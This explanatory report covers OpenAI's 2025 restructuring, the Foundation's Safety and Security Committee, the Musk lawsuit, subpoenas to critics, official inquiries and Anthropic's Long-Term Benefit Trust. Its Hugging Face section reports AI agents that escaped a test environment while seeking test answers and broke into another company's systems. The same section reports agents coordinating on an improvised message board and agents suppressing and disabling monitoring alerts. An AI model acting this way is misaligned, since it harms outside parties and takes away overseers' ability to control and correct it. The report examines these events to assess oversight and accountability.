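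The duty to put the mission first and the committee's approval right both depend on the phrase "safety and security", which neither agreement defines. Testing a model for its ability to make weapons clearly counts, but a contract with a military customer, cutting the staff who monitor models, or a campaign against a safety law might not. Not For Private Gain particularly criticized the exclusion of lobbying from the mission-only duty.

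The committee's approval right must be "consistent with current practice", meaning practice before the restructuring. Its authority comes from a resolution the nonprofit's board passed on 15 September 2024. OpenAI has published neither the resolution nor the contract that gives the committee this right, though Bonta was entitled to a copy of the contract, so the state can check its terms. The agreement on what staff and technology the company must lend the Foundation is also private, as are the details of the conflict-of-interest policy.

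The status of OpenAI's Charter is uncertain too. The memorandum obliges the company to publish the Charter, and Delaware secured a commitment to use the Charter's principles in carrying out the mission. Those principles include a promise to stop competing with a careful rival that is close to AGI. A lawyer in Jennings's office called the Charter "one of the key concessions". But OpenAI did not write the promise into the company's certificate of incorporation, a step Not For Private Gain considers necessary to make it legally binding.

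### Did the public win or lose?

Taylor wrote that the nonprofit "remains in control" and had become one of the best-resourced philanthropic organisations ever. Bonta said his office had secured concessions that protected the charity's assets and prioritised safety. Jennings had wanted to keep the company under the nonprofit's control, put the safety mission ahead of profit, and obtain fair treatment for the charity. She believed the commitments achieved these aims.

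Critics call the deal a loss because they compare it with the previous structure, in which the nonprofit controlled the whole business and profit was subordinate to the mission in every decision. The nonprofit now has a veto on safety and security and otherwise acts through the directors it appoints. The deal is much better for the charity than the December 2024 plan, and Not For Private Gain called it a "substantial improvement" while still judging the restructuring contrary to the mission. Mowshowitz is more critical, comparing the concessions to persuading a mugger to take half your money instead of all of it.

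The nonprofit also lost its general right to decide how AGI is used and who profits from it. Under the old arrangement, the nonprofit would govern AGI once OpenAI built it, and Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology excluded AGI. The nonprofit could in principle have decided that AGI was too dangerous to sell. The terms announced in October 2025 gave Microsoft rights to OpenAI's models until 2032, including any that qualify as AGI. The Foundation can still block an unsafe release through its committee.

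The attorneys general can reasonably answer part of this criticism. The old nonprofit formally had broader control, but its directors found in 2023 that it was hard to use. The new agreements replace some of that authority with specific duties, regular meetings and a state official's power to go to court over a missed commitment. Not For Private Gain itself acknowledged that this might lead the attorneys general to exercise more oversight in practice, though over a narrower range of decisions.

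The overlapping boards are harder to defend, because having different directors is useful when one board is supposed to supervise the other. At the closing, seven of the Foundation's eight directors also sat on the company's board, so supervising the company would have meant judging their own conduct. OpenAI explained that the overlap would "avoid fragmented governance".

Not For Private Gain adds that if the directors' main loyalty is to the company, the Foundation's powers mostly protect them from other large shareholders, such as Microsoft. The group cites a February 2025 newspaper report that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit as a defence against a hostile takeover by Musk. The report shows that management had its own reasons to want a friendly charity in control, but OpenAI's concern for the mission could still have been sincere, because the same voting rights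 can serve both the mission and management. According to Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025), OpenAI did not respond when reporters asked what would keep the Foundation independent.

### The word "safely"

A smaller dispute began in November 2025, when OpenAI's tax filing for 2024 became public. The filings for 2022 and 2023 had described its mission as building AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". The 2024 filing shortened this to ensuring "that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". Alnoor Ebrahim, a professor at Tufts University who first noticed the change, wrote that OpenAI was putting profits ahead of safety. He argued that it would be hard to hold the two boards accountable for safety when neither organisation's mission mentioned it.

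OpenAI says it rephrased the mission but kept the same goal. It dates the rewording to 2019, and its Charter had used nearly identical language since 2018. The filing for 2024 therefore brought the tax forms into line with wording that OpenAI had used publicly for years. The word "safely" appeared only in the 2022 and 2023 forms, though earlier ones referred to "safe AI technology". This history makes it doubtful that OpenAI deleted the word to prepare for the restructuring.

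Ebrahim's legal point is stronger than his inference about motives. The old company's operating agreement defined the mission as ensuring that "safe artificial general intelligence is developed and benefits all of humanity". The new company's directors must consider only the mission when deciding safety questions, but that mission no longer includes a safety standard. A director could argue that releasing a powerful model early benefits humanity on balance, even at considerable risk. The Charter's commitment to long-term safety would count against this argument if the directors treat the Charter as binding.

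The shorter wording also dropped the claim, present in every earlier filing, that OpenAI had no need to make money. This omission received less attention, but it reflects the restructuring more accurately, since OpenAI kept much of its language about safety.

### Musk v. Altman and the right to sue

The attorneys general chose to negotiate rather than sue. California law also lets a charity's own directors and officers sue over a breach of its purpose, and lets the attorney general authorise outsiders to do so. OpenAI's directors had approved the restructuring unanimously, so a suit from them was unlikely. Ordinary donors usually cannot sue, because a completed gift belongs to the charity. In an interview with Fortune (2025), Geeta Kohli Tewari, a professor at Delaware Law School, compared donors to parents who cannot control a grown child's career.

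Musk, who gave OpenAI $38 million in its early years, argued that he qualified for an exception to the usual limits on donor lawsuits. He said he had donated on the conditions that OpenAI share its technology openly and remain a nonprofit. A gift made for a specific charitable purpose can create a charitable trust, which the recipient must honour and the donor may be able to enforce. OpenAI answered that the donations were unconditional. If so, Musk had no more standing to sue than any other donor unhappy with a charity's direction.

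Elon Musk sued in federal court in August 2024, accusing OpenAI, Altman and Brockman of breaching a charitable trust, committing fraud and enriching themselves unjustly. He also accused Microsoft of helping them. He wanted the court to undo the reorganisation, remove Altman and Brockman, and make OpenAI and Microsoft give up as much as $180 billion in gains, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

In March 2025, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to block the conversion while the case continued. She called whether a trust existed "a toss-up", according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*. She found emails from OpenAI's founders "highly suggestive" but not enough, and some evidence implied that Musk had himself considered making OpenAI a for-profit company. She also indicated that if there was a trust, she would be inclined to stop the company from leaving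 the nonprofit's control. Two months later, OpenAI abandoned that part of its plan. It credited the attorneys general and civic leaders for the decision, but the judge's remark had given it another reason to compromise.

In January 2026 the judge sent Musk's case against OpenAI and Microsoft to trial. OpenAI had argued that Musk had no right to sue because he donated through an intermediary. The judge disagreed, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*. She found the evidence about the conditions on his donations unclear, so the question needed a trial. She narrowed the claims against Microsoft, according to MLex's *OpenAI, Microsoft fail to scuttle Musk's US claims over for-profit conversion* (2026), but Musk could still try to prove that Microsoft had aided a breach.

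After a three-week trial, the nine jurors took less than two hours on 18 May 2026 to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late. A three-year limit applied to his claims of breach of trust and unjust enrichment (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI had created its for-profit company in 2019 and taken its first billion dollars from Microsoft soon afterwards, so a donor who objected to commercialisation had grounds for complaint long before 2024. The jury's role was advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers accepted its finding at once and dismissed the claims. She said "a substantial amount of evidence" supported the finding (Michigan Public, 2026).

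OpenAI won the case without a ruling that its conduct had been lawful. The jury did not decide whether Musk's gifts had created a trust or whether OpenAI had broken one. It also did not decide the claim against Microsoft, or OpenAI's defence that Musk had acted improperly by trying to hire away its staff for a rival business, as Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* explains.

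Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" and announced an appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states (his post is reproduced in The Decoder, 2026). The judge suggested that the appeal would be difficult. Appeals courts rarely overturn findings of fact, and when Musk should have known of the grounds for his complaint is largely a question of fact. Even a successful appeal would probably lead to another trial before anyone decided whether a trust existed.

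Musk was also an awkward representative of the public because he ran a competing AI company that would have benefited from disruption at OpenAI, and his donations were a tiny fraction of the sum at stake. Those facts do not make his legal theory wrong, but they illustrate why the law prefers that an attorney general represent the public. An attorney general has no shares in a competitor and, in California, has ten years to sue over a breach of charitable trust. However, the public then depends on officials who have limited staff and may value a large employer's presence in the state. California's memorandum opens by listing the jobs and tax revenue that OpenAI brings, and its first numbered commitment is to keep OpenAI's headquarters there.

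### Subpoenas to OpenAI's critics

OpenAI also used the lawsuit to demand information from organisations that had opposed the restructuring. In American civil cases, each side can issue subpoenas requiring outsiders to hand over relevant documents. During 2025 OpenAI sent them to at least seven nonprofits, including the AI policy group Encode and The Midas Project, which monitors AI companies.

Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, wrote that October that a sheriff's deputy had served him with a subpoena from OpenAI at home as he sat down to dinner with his wife. He said OpenAI asked for his private messages with California legislators, college students and former OpenAI employees. Encode was then supporting SB 53, the state's AI safety bill. Calvin accused OpenAI of using Musk's lawsuit as a pretext to intimidate its critics, and said that Musk did not fund Encode.

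Jason Kwon, by then OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Encode had itself entered the dispute by filing a brief supporting Musk's attempt to block the restructuring. He said that several organisations had begun criticising OpenAI after Musk sued, and that OpenAI wanted to know who was funding them and whether they were coordinating with Musk. He described the subpoenas as a normal part of litigation.

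OpenAI had a fair reason to ask Encode about Musk, because it could have mattered to the case if a competitor had secretly funded a supposedly independent campaign. That reason did not justify the requests Calvin described. His conversations with legislators about a safety bill had little to do with whether Musk's donations created a trust in the 2010s, and OpenAI could have asked about Musk's money without demanding those conversations. Joshua Achiam, who led OpenAI's mission alignment team, publicly disagreed with the company about the subpoenas, writing that "this doesn't seem great".

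Answering a subpoena takes lawyers and time, which a company worth $500 billion can spare more easily than a charity with a handful of staff. A subpoena can therefore discourage criticism even if the sender did not intend it to. Encode was not discouraged, and Calvin signed Not For Private Gain's assessment of the restructuring a few weeks after describing the subpoena. He also signed its review of OpenAI's compliance in September 2026.

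## The OpenAI Foundation's first year of oversight

The October 2025 agreements let the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) halt a model's release. The committee works in private, and OpenAI has published little about its decisions. Most of what outsiders know about its first year comes from court testimony, OpenAI's accounts of one serious incident, and the work of critics.

### Two formal delays

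Zico Kolter, who chairs the committee, testified in *Musk v. Altman* on 12 May 2026. According to the transcript quoted by Not For Private Gain, he said that the committee had twice "formally requested a delay of models". On many other occasions, he said, its requests for information or more data before its final review had also delayed models. He said the company had not pushed back.

This testimony partly answers Robert Weissman's complaint in 2025 that nobody could point to a case in which the nonprofit had imposed its values on the company. But Kolter did not identify the models, and the public does not know how long the delays lasted, what worried the committee or what OpenAI changed before release. The delays may have been as minor as a two-day wait for a missing test result or as substantial as a two-month wait for a safer model. One or both could have come before the restructuring,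 since the committee has had its authority since September 2024.

The lack of pushback is hard to interpret. Managers may respect the committee, or the committee may have asked only for delays that caused them little trouble. Either way, the lack of pushback does not show what would happen if the committee tried to stop a product on which the company's revenue depended.

### The Hugging Face incident

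OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 21 July that its models had left a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been testing the models' hacking ability, and the models were apparently looking for the test answers. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that about 700 AI agents took part in the attack, which lasted roughly two and a half days. Hugging Face found that the agents had gained access to five customer datasets.

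Some OpenAI staff had seen signs of trouble weeks earlier. In late May, an internal team noticed cases of forbidden internet access and an agent using an improvised message board, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). According to Not For Private Gain, staff traced suspicious activity to the hacking test on 27 June but advised that stopping it "was not required". On 4 July, the agents' activity caused an outage in an internal service. The security team closed the weaknesses it had found, and the tests resumed within days. OpenAI says the leaders handling this outage did not know about the message board or understand its significance.

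The break-in followed over the weekend of 11 July. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an AI agent had compromised its systems, but it did not know whose agent it was. OpenAI says its own monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, its investigators linked the alarm to the break-in the next day, and it then notified Hugging Face. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, gives a different account in the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed that November. He alleges that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. In both accounts, Hugging Face detected the attack by OpenAI's models before OpenAI did.

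OpenAI had software that reads models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but did not run it on these tests. OpenAI later calculated that the software's current version would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. The company had also left off protections that it applies to public products, because it wanted to measure the models' maximum capabilities.

Employees decided how to test an unreleased model, how closely to watch it, what to do when agents got around their restrictions, and when to restart. These choices clearly concerned safety and security, and on such matters the restructuring agreements allow OpenAI Group's directors to consider only the mission. But this duty binds directors, and no public evidence shows that any director knew of the choices before the alarm on 19 July. If none did, the duty had no effect on the choices. Critics can fairly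 answer that directors' decisions about what managers must report to them are also decisions about safety.

The committee's best-known power, vetoing releases, did not apply to the incident either. OpenAI says the model mainly responsible was a research prototype that it never intended to release. But the committee also oversees safety practices during development, so it could have asked how OpenAI contained models under test. It is unknown whether the committee did so.

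After the disclosure, OpenAI said the committee was overseeing its review and receiving regular briefings on new controls. It has not said whether the committee learned of the May observation, the June advice or the July outage when each occurred. The leaders responding to the outage did not know about the message board, so the committee probably did not either.

OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and said it should never have happened. It paused some training of models intended for release, moved staff to security and alignment work, and isolated its test environments more strictly. It now requires reasoning monitors whenever it trains or tests its more capable models with tools. For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The new monitoring adds about 20% to computing costs, according to Constantin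 (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, and OpenAI's willingness to accept that expense suggests that it does not care only about speed.

The changes did not end the problem. In October, OpenAI reported that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI's August account of its new incident procedures mentions rules on who may stop or restart a run, but does not give the Foundation's committee a role in them.

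### The critics' assessments

In early September 2026, Not For Private Gain published a review of 20 commitments in the restructuring agreements. The group had opposed the restructuring and based its review on public information.

| Commitment | Critics' verdict | Ground |
|---|---|---|
| Keep both headquarters in California | Compliant | OpenAI is still based in San Francisco |
| Foundation appoints and can remove company directors | Compliant | It still holds the Class N stock |
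| Company and Foundation share one mission | Compliant | No announced change |
| Publish the Charter | Compliant | It is online, including the promise to stop competing |
| Committee can require safety measures | Compliant | Kolter's testimony about delays |
| Foundation directors serve the mission and the public | Presumed compliant | No announced change |
| Hold charitable assets in California | Presumed compliant | No sign that they have moved |
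| Foundation must approve major company changes | Presumed compliant | No sign of a change without approval |
| Committee has a contractual right of approval | Presumed compliant | The committee exists, but the contract is private |
| Committee's chair is not a company director and can observe company board meetings | Presumed compliant | Kolter is still chair |
| Leaders meet the attorney general's office regularly | Presumed compliant | Nothing about the meetings is public |
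| Give 21 days' notice of certain changes | Presumed compliant | No known event required notice |
| Train directors who sit on both boards | Presumed compliant | No public confirmation, and none expected |
| Reduce risks to teenagers and others | Partially compliant | OpenAI added protections that lawsuits and experts call inadequate |
| Consider only the mission on safety and security | Potentially noncompliant | The Hugging Face incident and others |
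| Supply the Foundation with staff and resources | Potentially noncompliant | No visible oversight staff and no chief executive |
| Have a majority of independent company directors | Potentially noncompliant | Most directors have ties to OpenAI's business |
| Maintain conflict policies and three independent committees | Uncertain | No public confirmation that the committees exist |
| Appoint a second director who serves only the Foundation | To be determined | None yet, with the deadline in late October |
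| Publish a yearly report on the mission | To be determined | None yet |

The critics found no definite breach. Eight of their verdicts are presumptions, based mainly on the absence of news to the contrary. This could be mild support for OpenAI or evidence that outsiders cannot check most of the deal.

The critics doubt the mission-only duty largely because of how many incidents there were and how serious they were. This is weak evidence about the directors' motives, because directors who cared only about the mission could still fail to prevent an accident. A case in which OpenAI knowingly accepted more risk for a commercial benefit would be better evidence. The critics pointed to a press report that a technique used in Astra, OpenAI's next major model, made the model smarter and cheaper but harder to monitor. OpenAI's safety documentation for GPT-6 Astra then reported a substantial decline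 in how well monitors could use the model's written reasoning, according to InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026). If the technique caused the decline, the directors should be able to explain how accepting it served the mission.

The critics also examined OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its rules for deciding when a model is too dangerous to develop further or release. OpenAI had promised to consider updating it at least once a year, but the version in force in early September dated from April 2025. That version did not mention the committee's power to halt a release. It also contained no safeguards for models at the highest level of risk, "Critical", because OpenAI planned to add them before any model reached that level. OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* on 1 September that Astra had reached it for hacking. The company had begun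 to rewrite the rules only in August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

In May OpenAI had published a second set of rules to comply with California's SB 53 and European requirements. These rules are narrower. They apply mostly to models that outsiders can use, and they do not require OpenAI to stop developing a model that reaches the Critical level. Under SB 53, a developer that breaks its published rules can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The critics infer that OpenAI made only its weaker promises legally binding. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that another watchdog had accused OpenAI in February of violating SB 53 when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, and that OpenAI denied the accusation.

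The *OpenAI Report Card*, published in October, was harsher. Its critics had already complained to Bonta in May that the boards lacked safeguards for independent oversight. The report concluded that OpenAI had met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control "but not the intent". It also accused OpenAI of removing safety from its mission and closing four safety teams in about two years. The last was the Preparedness team, which the report says OpenAI dissolved just before the Hugging Face incident.

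The accusation about the mission is the weaker of the two because OpenAI had publicly used nearly the same wording since 2018. Closing the teams matters more to oversight, as the committee has no known staff of its own and depends on people inside the company to find problems.

OpenAI has answered its critics mostly in general terms. Its spokesperson Drew Pusateri told Boone that the company had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand and correct its models' behaviour, and cited the technical and independent reports it had published. Altman told the UN Security Council on 23 September that OpenAI had slowed down unilaterally before and would do so again (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*). The training pause that summer supports his claim. In these replies, neither Pusateri nor Altman explained what the Foundation, as distinct from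 the company's managers, contributed to these decisions.

### Staff, directors and outside interests

The Foundation made its first full-time hires in March 2026, nearly five months after the restructuring. The announced hires work on grants and general operations, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence of anyone hired to help the Foundation supervise the company. The agents in the Hugging Face incident exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. To examine that much evidence, a committee of part-time directors would have to rely on the company's staff or hire outsiders.

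Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, described the division of work differently from the agreements. He testified that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and that the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization". He was answering a question about safety research, which the Foundation has no duty to conduct, so he may not have meant to describe its full role. The description is still surprising from the Foundation's chair, because one of its committees can stop the company from releasing a model.

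On 21 July, the day it disclosed the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI announced David Vélez, who runs the digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, who runs the bank BNY, as new directors on both boards. All of the Foundation's ten directors except Kolter then also sat on the company's board.

On 9 September the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, meeting the requirement for a second separate director about seven weeks before the deadline. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center. He was also a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy when it made its 2017 grant to OpenAI. He joined the safety committee and attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer, according to the OpenAI Foundation.

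Christiano's appointment addresses one of the committee's main weaknesses, because he can judge technical evidence without relying on managers to interpret it. The *OpenAI Report Card* suggests that the appointment may have been a public relations move during an uproar over safety. The timing supports that suspicion, but a company seeking only good publicity could have chosen someone less likely to object than Christiano, who has long taken seriously the possibility that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe.

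Christiano also works for the US government as a senior technical adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests advanced models. According to the Foundation's announcement, he will recuse himself "as a Senior Technical Advisor" from all OpenAI matters and all model evaluations. The wording suggests that the recusal applies only to his government job, since he could hardly serve on the Foundation's committee under such a restriction. The recusal protects OpenAI's competitors from having an OpenAI Foundation director evaluate their models, but the government loses his help with evaluations.

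Even with Christiano on the Foundation's board, nine of its 11 directors also sit on the company's board. If replacing the company's directors takes a majority of six votes, Christiano and Kolter, the other two, would need votes from four directors who sit on both boards.

Many directors also have interests in businesses that deal with OpenAI. Not For Private Gain counted six such directors before Christiano joined. Taylor runs Sierra, which builds chatbots with OpenAI's models, and Adam D'Angelo runs Quora, whose chatbot service is a large OpenAI customer. Vélez's and Vince's banks are customers too. Adebayo Ogunlesi's investment firm is a partner in a $30 billion fund for AI data centres. Altman has stakes worth more than $2 billion in about nine companies that do business with OpenAI, including around $1.7 billion in the energy company Helion, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*.

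The most contested deal is OpenAI's $20 billion contract with the chipmaker Cerebras, signed about two months after the restructuring agreements. Altman, D'Angelo and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, all owned shares in Cerebras. EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of critics, called this "evidence of self-dealing" in a letter to Bonta reported by ArcaMax. It argued that the holdings should have triggered both OpenAI's disclosure policy and a California procedure for approving deals in which a charity's directors have a financial interest.

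OpenAI needs a great many chips, so the contract may have been a good one. But the people with shares should have disclosed them and stayed out of the decision, and outsiders cannot check whether they did without the details of the conflict policy. These interests also matter for safety, because a long pause in training would reduce OpenAI's need for chips, power and data centres. A director who had invested in its suppliers could therefore lose money by voting for a pause, even without owning OpenAI stock.

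OpenAI Group can probably still meet the requirement for a majority of independent directors, because Altman is the only manager on its board and the board decides whose outside ties matter. The EyesOnOpenAI coalition had asked Bonta in May to evaluate whether the Foundation's governance protected against conflicts of interest from such ties, according to the Economic Security Project, which has an affiliate in the coalition.

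### The Astra releases and the missing report

The Astra models gave the committee its clearest opportunity to use its veto. Fried (2026) reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities* that OpenAI planned a broad release of the first model but limited its strongest hacking tools to a small group of testers. On 29 September, Kobie (2026) reported in *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* that the company was holding back the next version because it did not stay within the scope of its tasks. A later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, was publicly available by December.

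Outsiders cannot tell whether the committee demanded the restrictions and the hold, approved a plan that managers brought to it, or only received a briefing. They therefore cannot tell whether the Foundation restrained the company. OpenAI could settle the question by publishing the committee's decision on each model, with sensitive details removed.

The limits of the committee's authority are also uncertain. Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to reveal whether the committee had reviewed the company's February 2026 contract with the Pentagon. The agreements do not settle whether such a contract counts as a safety decision.

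OpenAI could answer these questions in its yearly report on the mission. It had not published one by early September, and there is no sign that it had by early December. If the first year began when the restructuring closed on 28 October 2025, the report is overdue. The Foundation also had no chief executive in early September. When it announced Christiano's appointment a few days later, Taylor, who also chairs the company's board, was quoted on its behalf. It is unclear whether the Foundation has since hired a chief executive.

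### The official inquiries

In September 2026, Bonta, whose office had negotiated the restructuring agreement with OpenAI, announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident. His office announced a subpoena at the end of that month (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). On 16 November he sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group in San Francisco.

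He accuses them of misleading the public about safety and of testing, without proper oversight, models they knew to be dangerous. According to Xinhua, OpenAI had told his office that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 cases. He also alleges that OpenAI obstructed his investigation by answering subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*). If so, the regular meetings required by the restructuring agreement did not give the state the information it needed.

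Pusateri replied that the suit appeared to single out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI laboratory had identified, and OpenAI said it would continue to work constructively with Bonta's office. Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed or faced reports of similar break-ins by their models. Not For Private Gain answers that OpenAI's case was more serious because hundreds of agents coordinated and staff had noticed the problem early but had not properly fixed it.

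Bonta is suing under California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws rather than directly enforcing the restructuring agreement, so he does not have to prove what directors were thinking when they made safety decisions. This approach also puts the Foundation in an awkward position. Under the agreement, it is supposed to supervise the company for the public, but the state is now suing both and refers to them together as "OpenAI" in its complaint.

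The law sets a penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two defendants, the penalties would total only $400,000, though it could count violations differently. Bonta also wants OpenAI to surrender profits from the alleged practices and to obey court orders about how it tests models. These orders would probably matter more to OpenAI than the penalties, and would give a judge some of the supervisory role that the agreement gave the committee.

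Federal inquiries are at an earlier stage. In October the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents and safeguards, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*. Ogles (2026), who chairs a House subcommittee on cybersecurity, had written to Altman about the incident in July, and the Office of Rep. Casar published a letter asking OpenAI to release the relevant logs. The House Oversight Committee is separately investigating Altman's business interests, and ten state attorneys general have asked the Securities and Exchange Commission to examine them before OpenAI sells shares to the public.

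On 4 December, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month. The Commission can fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide turnover. According to The Next Web, some lawyers argue that a research exemption puts the testing of unreleased models outside the Commission's authority.

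### What a stock market listing would change

OpenAI reportedly plans to list its shares in 2027 or sooner. The Foundation's control rests on its Class N stock, so a listing would not by itself end that control. Reducing that stock's rights would require the Foundation's consent and notice to the attorney general, but nearly all the directors who would give that consent also sit on the board of the company seeking to list.

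Selling new shares would make it somewhat easier for other stockholders to reach the two-thirds vote they need to remove the Foundation's appointees. Not For Private Gain estimates that the Foundation's stake may already have fallen from 26% to about 22%. If votes are proportional to shares, removing a director against the Foundation's wishes would now take about 86% of the other stockholders' votes, compared with 90% at the time of the restructuring. If new shares then made up a tenth of the company, it would take about 83%. The Foundation would still choose the removed director's replacement.

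The committee's right of approval is in a separate contract, and Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the right would remain in force after a listing. The memorandum with California would continue to require it. A listing could also help outsiders, because OpenAI would have to tell investors who controls the company and what might limit its profits. One such limit is the committee's power to stop OpenAI from releasing its best model, which investors would want explained.

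## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

The Long-Term Benefit Trust has the right to elect and remove four of the seven directors on Anthropic's board. Since Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, seven of its co-founders have controlled the elections for the other three seats. The trustees cannot halt a model's release, whereas OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can. The Trust's actual power depends on whether it uses its right to elect and remove directors, and on how easily somebody else could take that right away.

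### The 2023 design

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust began as a "Long-Term Benefit Committee" in the company's 2021 agreements with early investors, which provided for the committee to elect its first director in 2023. In the meantime, lawyers looked for weaknesses in the plan, and in September 2023 Anthropic announced the resulting trust, with five trustees.

Anthropic justified the Trust with an argument about externalities, the costs and benefits of a business deal for people who took no part in it. Customers can demand better terms or refuse to buy, but a person harmed by an AI system they never used has no such chance. Because directors answer only to stockholders, Anthropic expected ordinary corporate governance to serve the public worse as a technology's external effects grew, and it thought the effects of AI might be larger than any before. Public benefit status alone gave directors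 little incentive to consider outsiders, because stockholders would still choose the directors. Under the Trust, people who could not profit from a higher share price would choose most of them.

The Trust's power comes from its Class T stock, which carries the right to elect and remove certain directors but no claim on profits. The Trust has the same purpose as the company. Although the trustees own no part of Anthropic, they must ensure that it balances its stockholders' financial interests with its public purpose and the interests of the people it affects.

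Anthropic gave the Trust its seats gradually, as time passed and the company raised more money. It promised that the Trust would elect a majority of the board within four years. Anthropic reasoned that a young company works best with few people to consult, and that outside checks become more important as its effects on society grow. Going gradually also left time to correct mistakes. At the same time, Anthropic created a board seat for its newer investors so that they would have their own director "into the future".

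Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year of searching and interviewing. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. Management therefore has no formal say over who joins now, though it had a great deal of say over the first five. Kevin Frazier, the law and AI scholar, told Stokel-Walker that relying on five people was "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". He thought the founders' role in picking the first trustees could help preserve the mission or cast doubt on the trustees' independence.

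Anthropic wanted the trustees to concentrate on extreme risks and did not expect them to interfere in ordinary commercial decisions. For example, they could make sure that executives had reason to test future models for catastrophic dangers, or to protect those models from theft by foreign governments, even if that meant reaching the market later. The Class T stock also entitles the Trust to advance notice of some major actions, which, according to loops, include transferring a sufficiently capable model to somebody else and transferring a majority of the company's shares. Notice does not let the trustees forbid either action, but it gives them time to speak to the directors they elected, or to replace them.

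### Trustees and directors since 2023

Two of the first five trustees, Paul Christiano and Jason Matheny, knew AI research or policy well. Christiano was a former OpenAI researcher, and Matheny ran the RAND Corporation, a policy research organisation. The other three came from charities. Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, ran the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Kanika Bahl ran the global health charity Evidence Action; and Zach Robinson ran the American branch of Effective Ventures, which housed several effective altruism projects.

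Matheny left in December 2023 and Christiano in April 2024, when he took a government post in AI safety. That left three trustees until June 2025, when Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank, joined. According to Anthropic, Bahl and Robinson left early in 2026, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, joined. Anthropic (2026) announced the appointment of Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, on 9 July.

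Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* that Cuéllar left the Trust in August to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer. Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist, joined in October, which brought the Trust to four trustees and left one seat empty. By this count, the Trust has not had its full five members since Matheny left, and only Shah remains of the original trustees.

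The Trust was also slow to fill its seats on Anthropic's board. Its first director, Jay Kreps, a co-founder of the data-software company Confluent, joined in May 2024. The Information reported that the Trust then controlled one of five seats and would gain a majority at an unspecified date. Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, joined in May 2025, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, in February 2026. The announcement of Liddell's appointment did not mention who had chosen him, so loops worked this out by elimination.

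On 14 April 2026 the Trust appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, to Anthropic's board, and Anthropic announced that directors chosen by the Trust now formed a majority. This was well within the four years Anthropic had allowed. But founders and investors had chosen most of the board for the first two and a half years after Anthropic announced the Trust, while the company grew from a small laboratory into one of the leading developers.

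### Four seats, three directors

Before the listing, holders of common stock elected two directors, Dario and Daniela Amodei. Holders of voting preferred stock, mostly outside investors, elected a third, Yasmin Razavi. The Trust elected the remaining four, who could outvote the other three if they all voted together.

Kreps resigned in May, less than six weeks after the Trust gained its majority. Loops presumed that he had a conflict of interest. His departure left the board evenly divided, and the certificate of incorporation then in force allowed the chief executive to break ties on any matter in which the chief executive had no conflict of interest.

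One empty seat had moved control of a contested vote from the Trust's appointees to the chief executive, Dario Amodei. If the six directors split three to three over releasing a dangerous model, with the Trust's appointees against it and the stockholders' directors in favour, Amodei could decide for release. The Trust's appointees could stop the release only by persuading one of the stockholders' directors.

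In a vote to dismiss Amodei, he would presumably have a conflict of interest and could not break a tie. But a tied motion fails, so he would keep his job unless he abstained or one of the other two directors voted to dismiss him.

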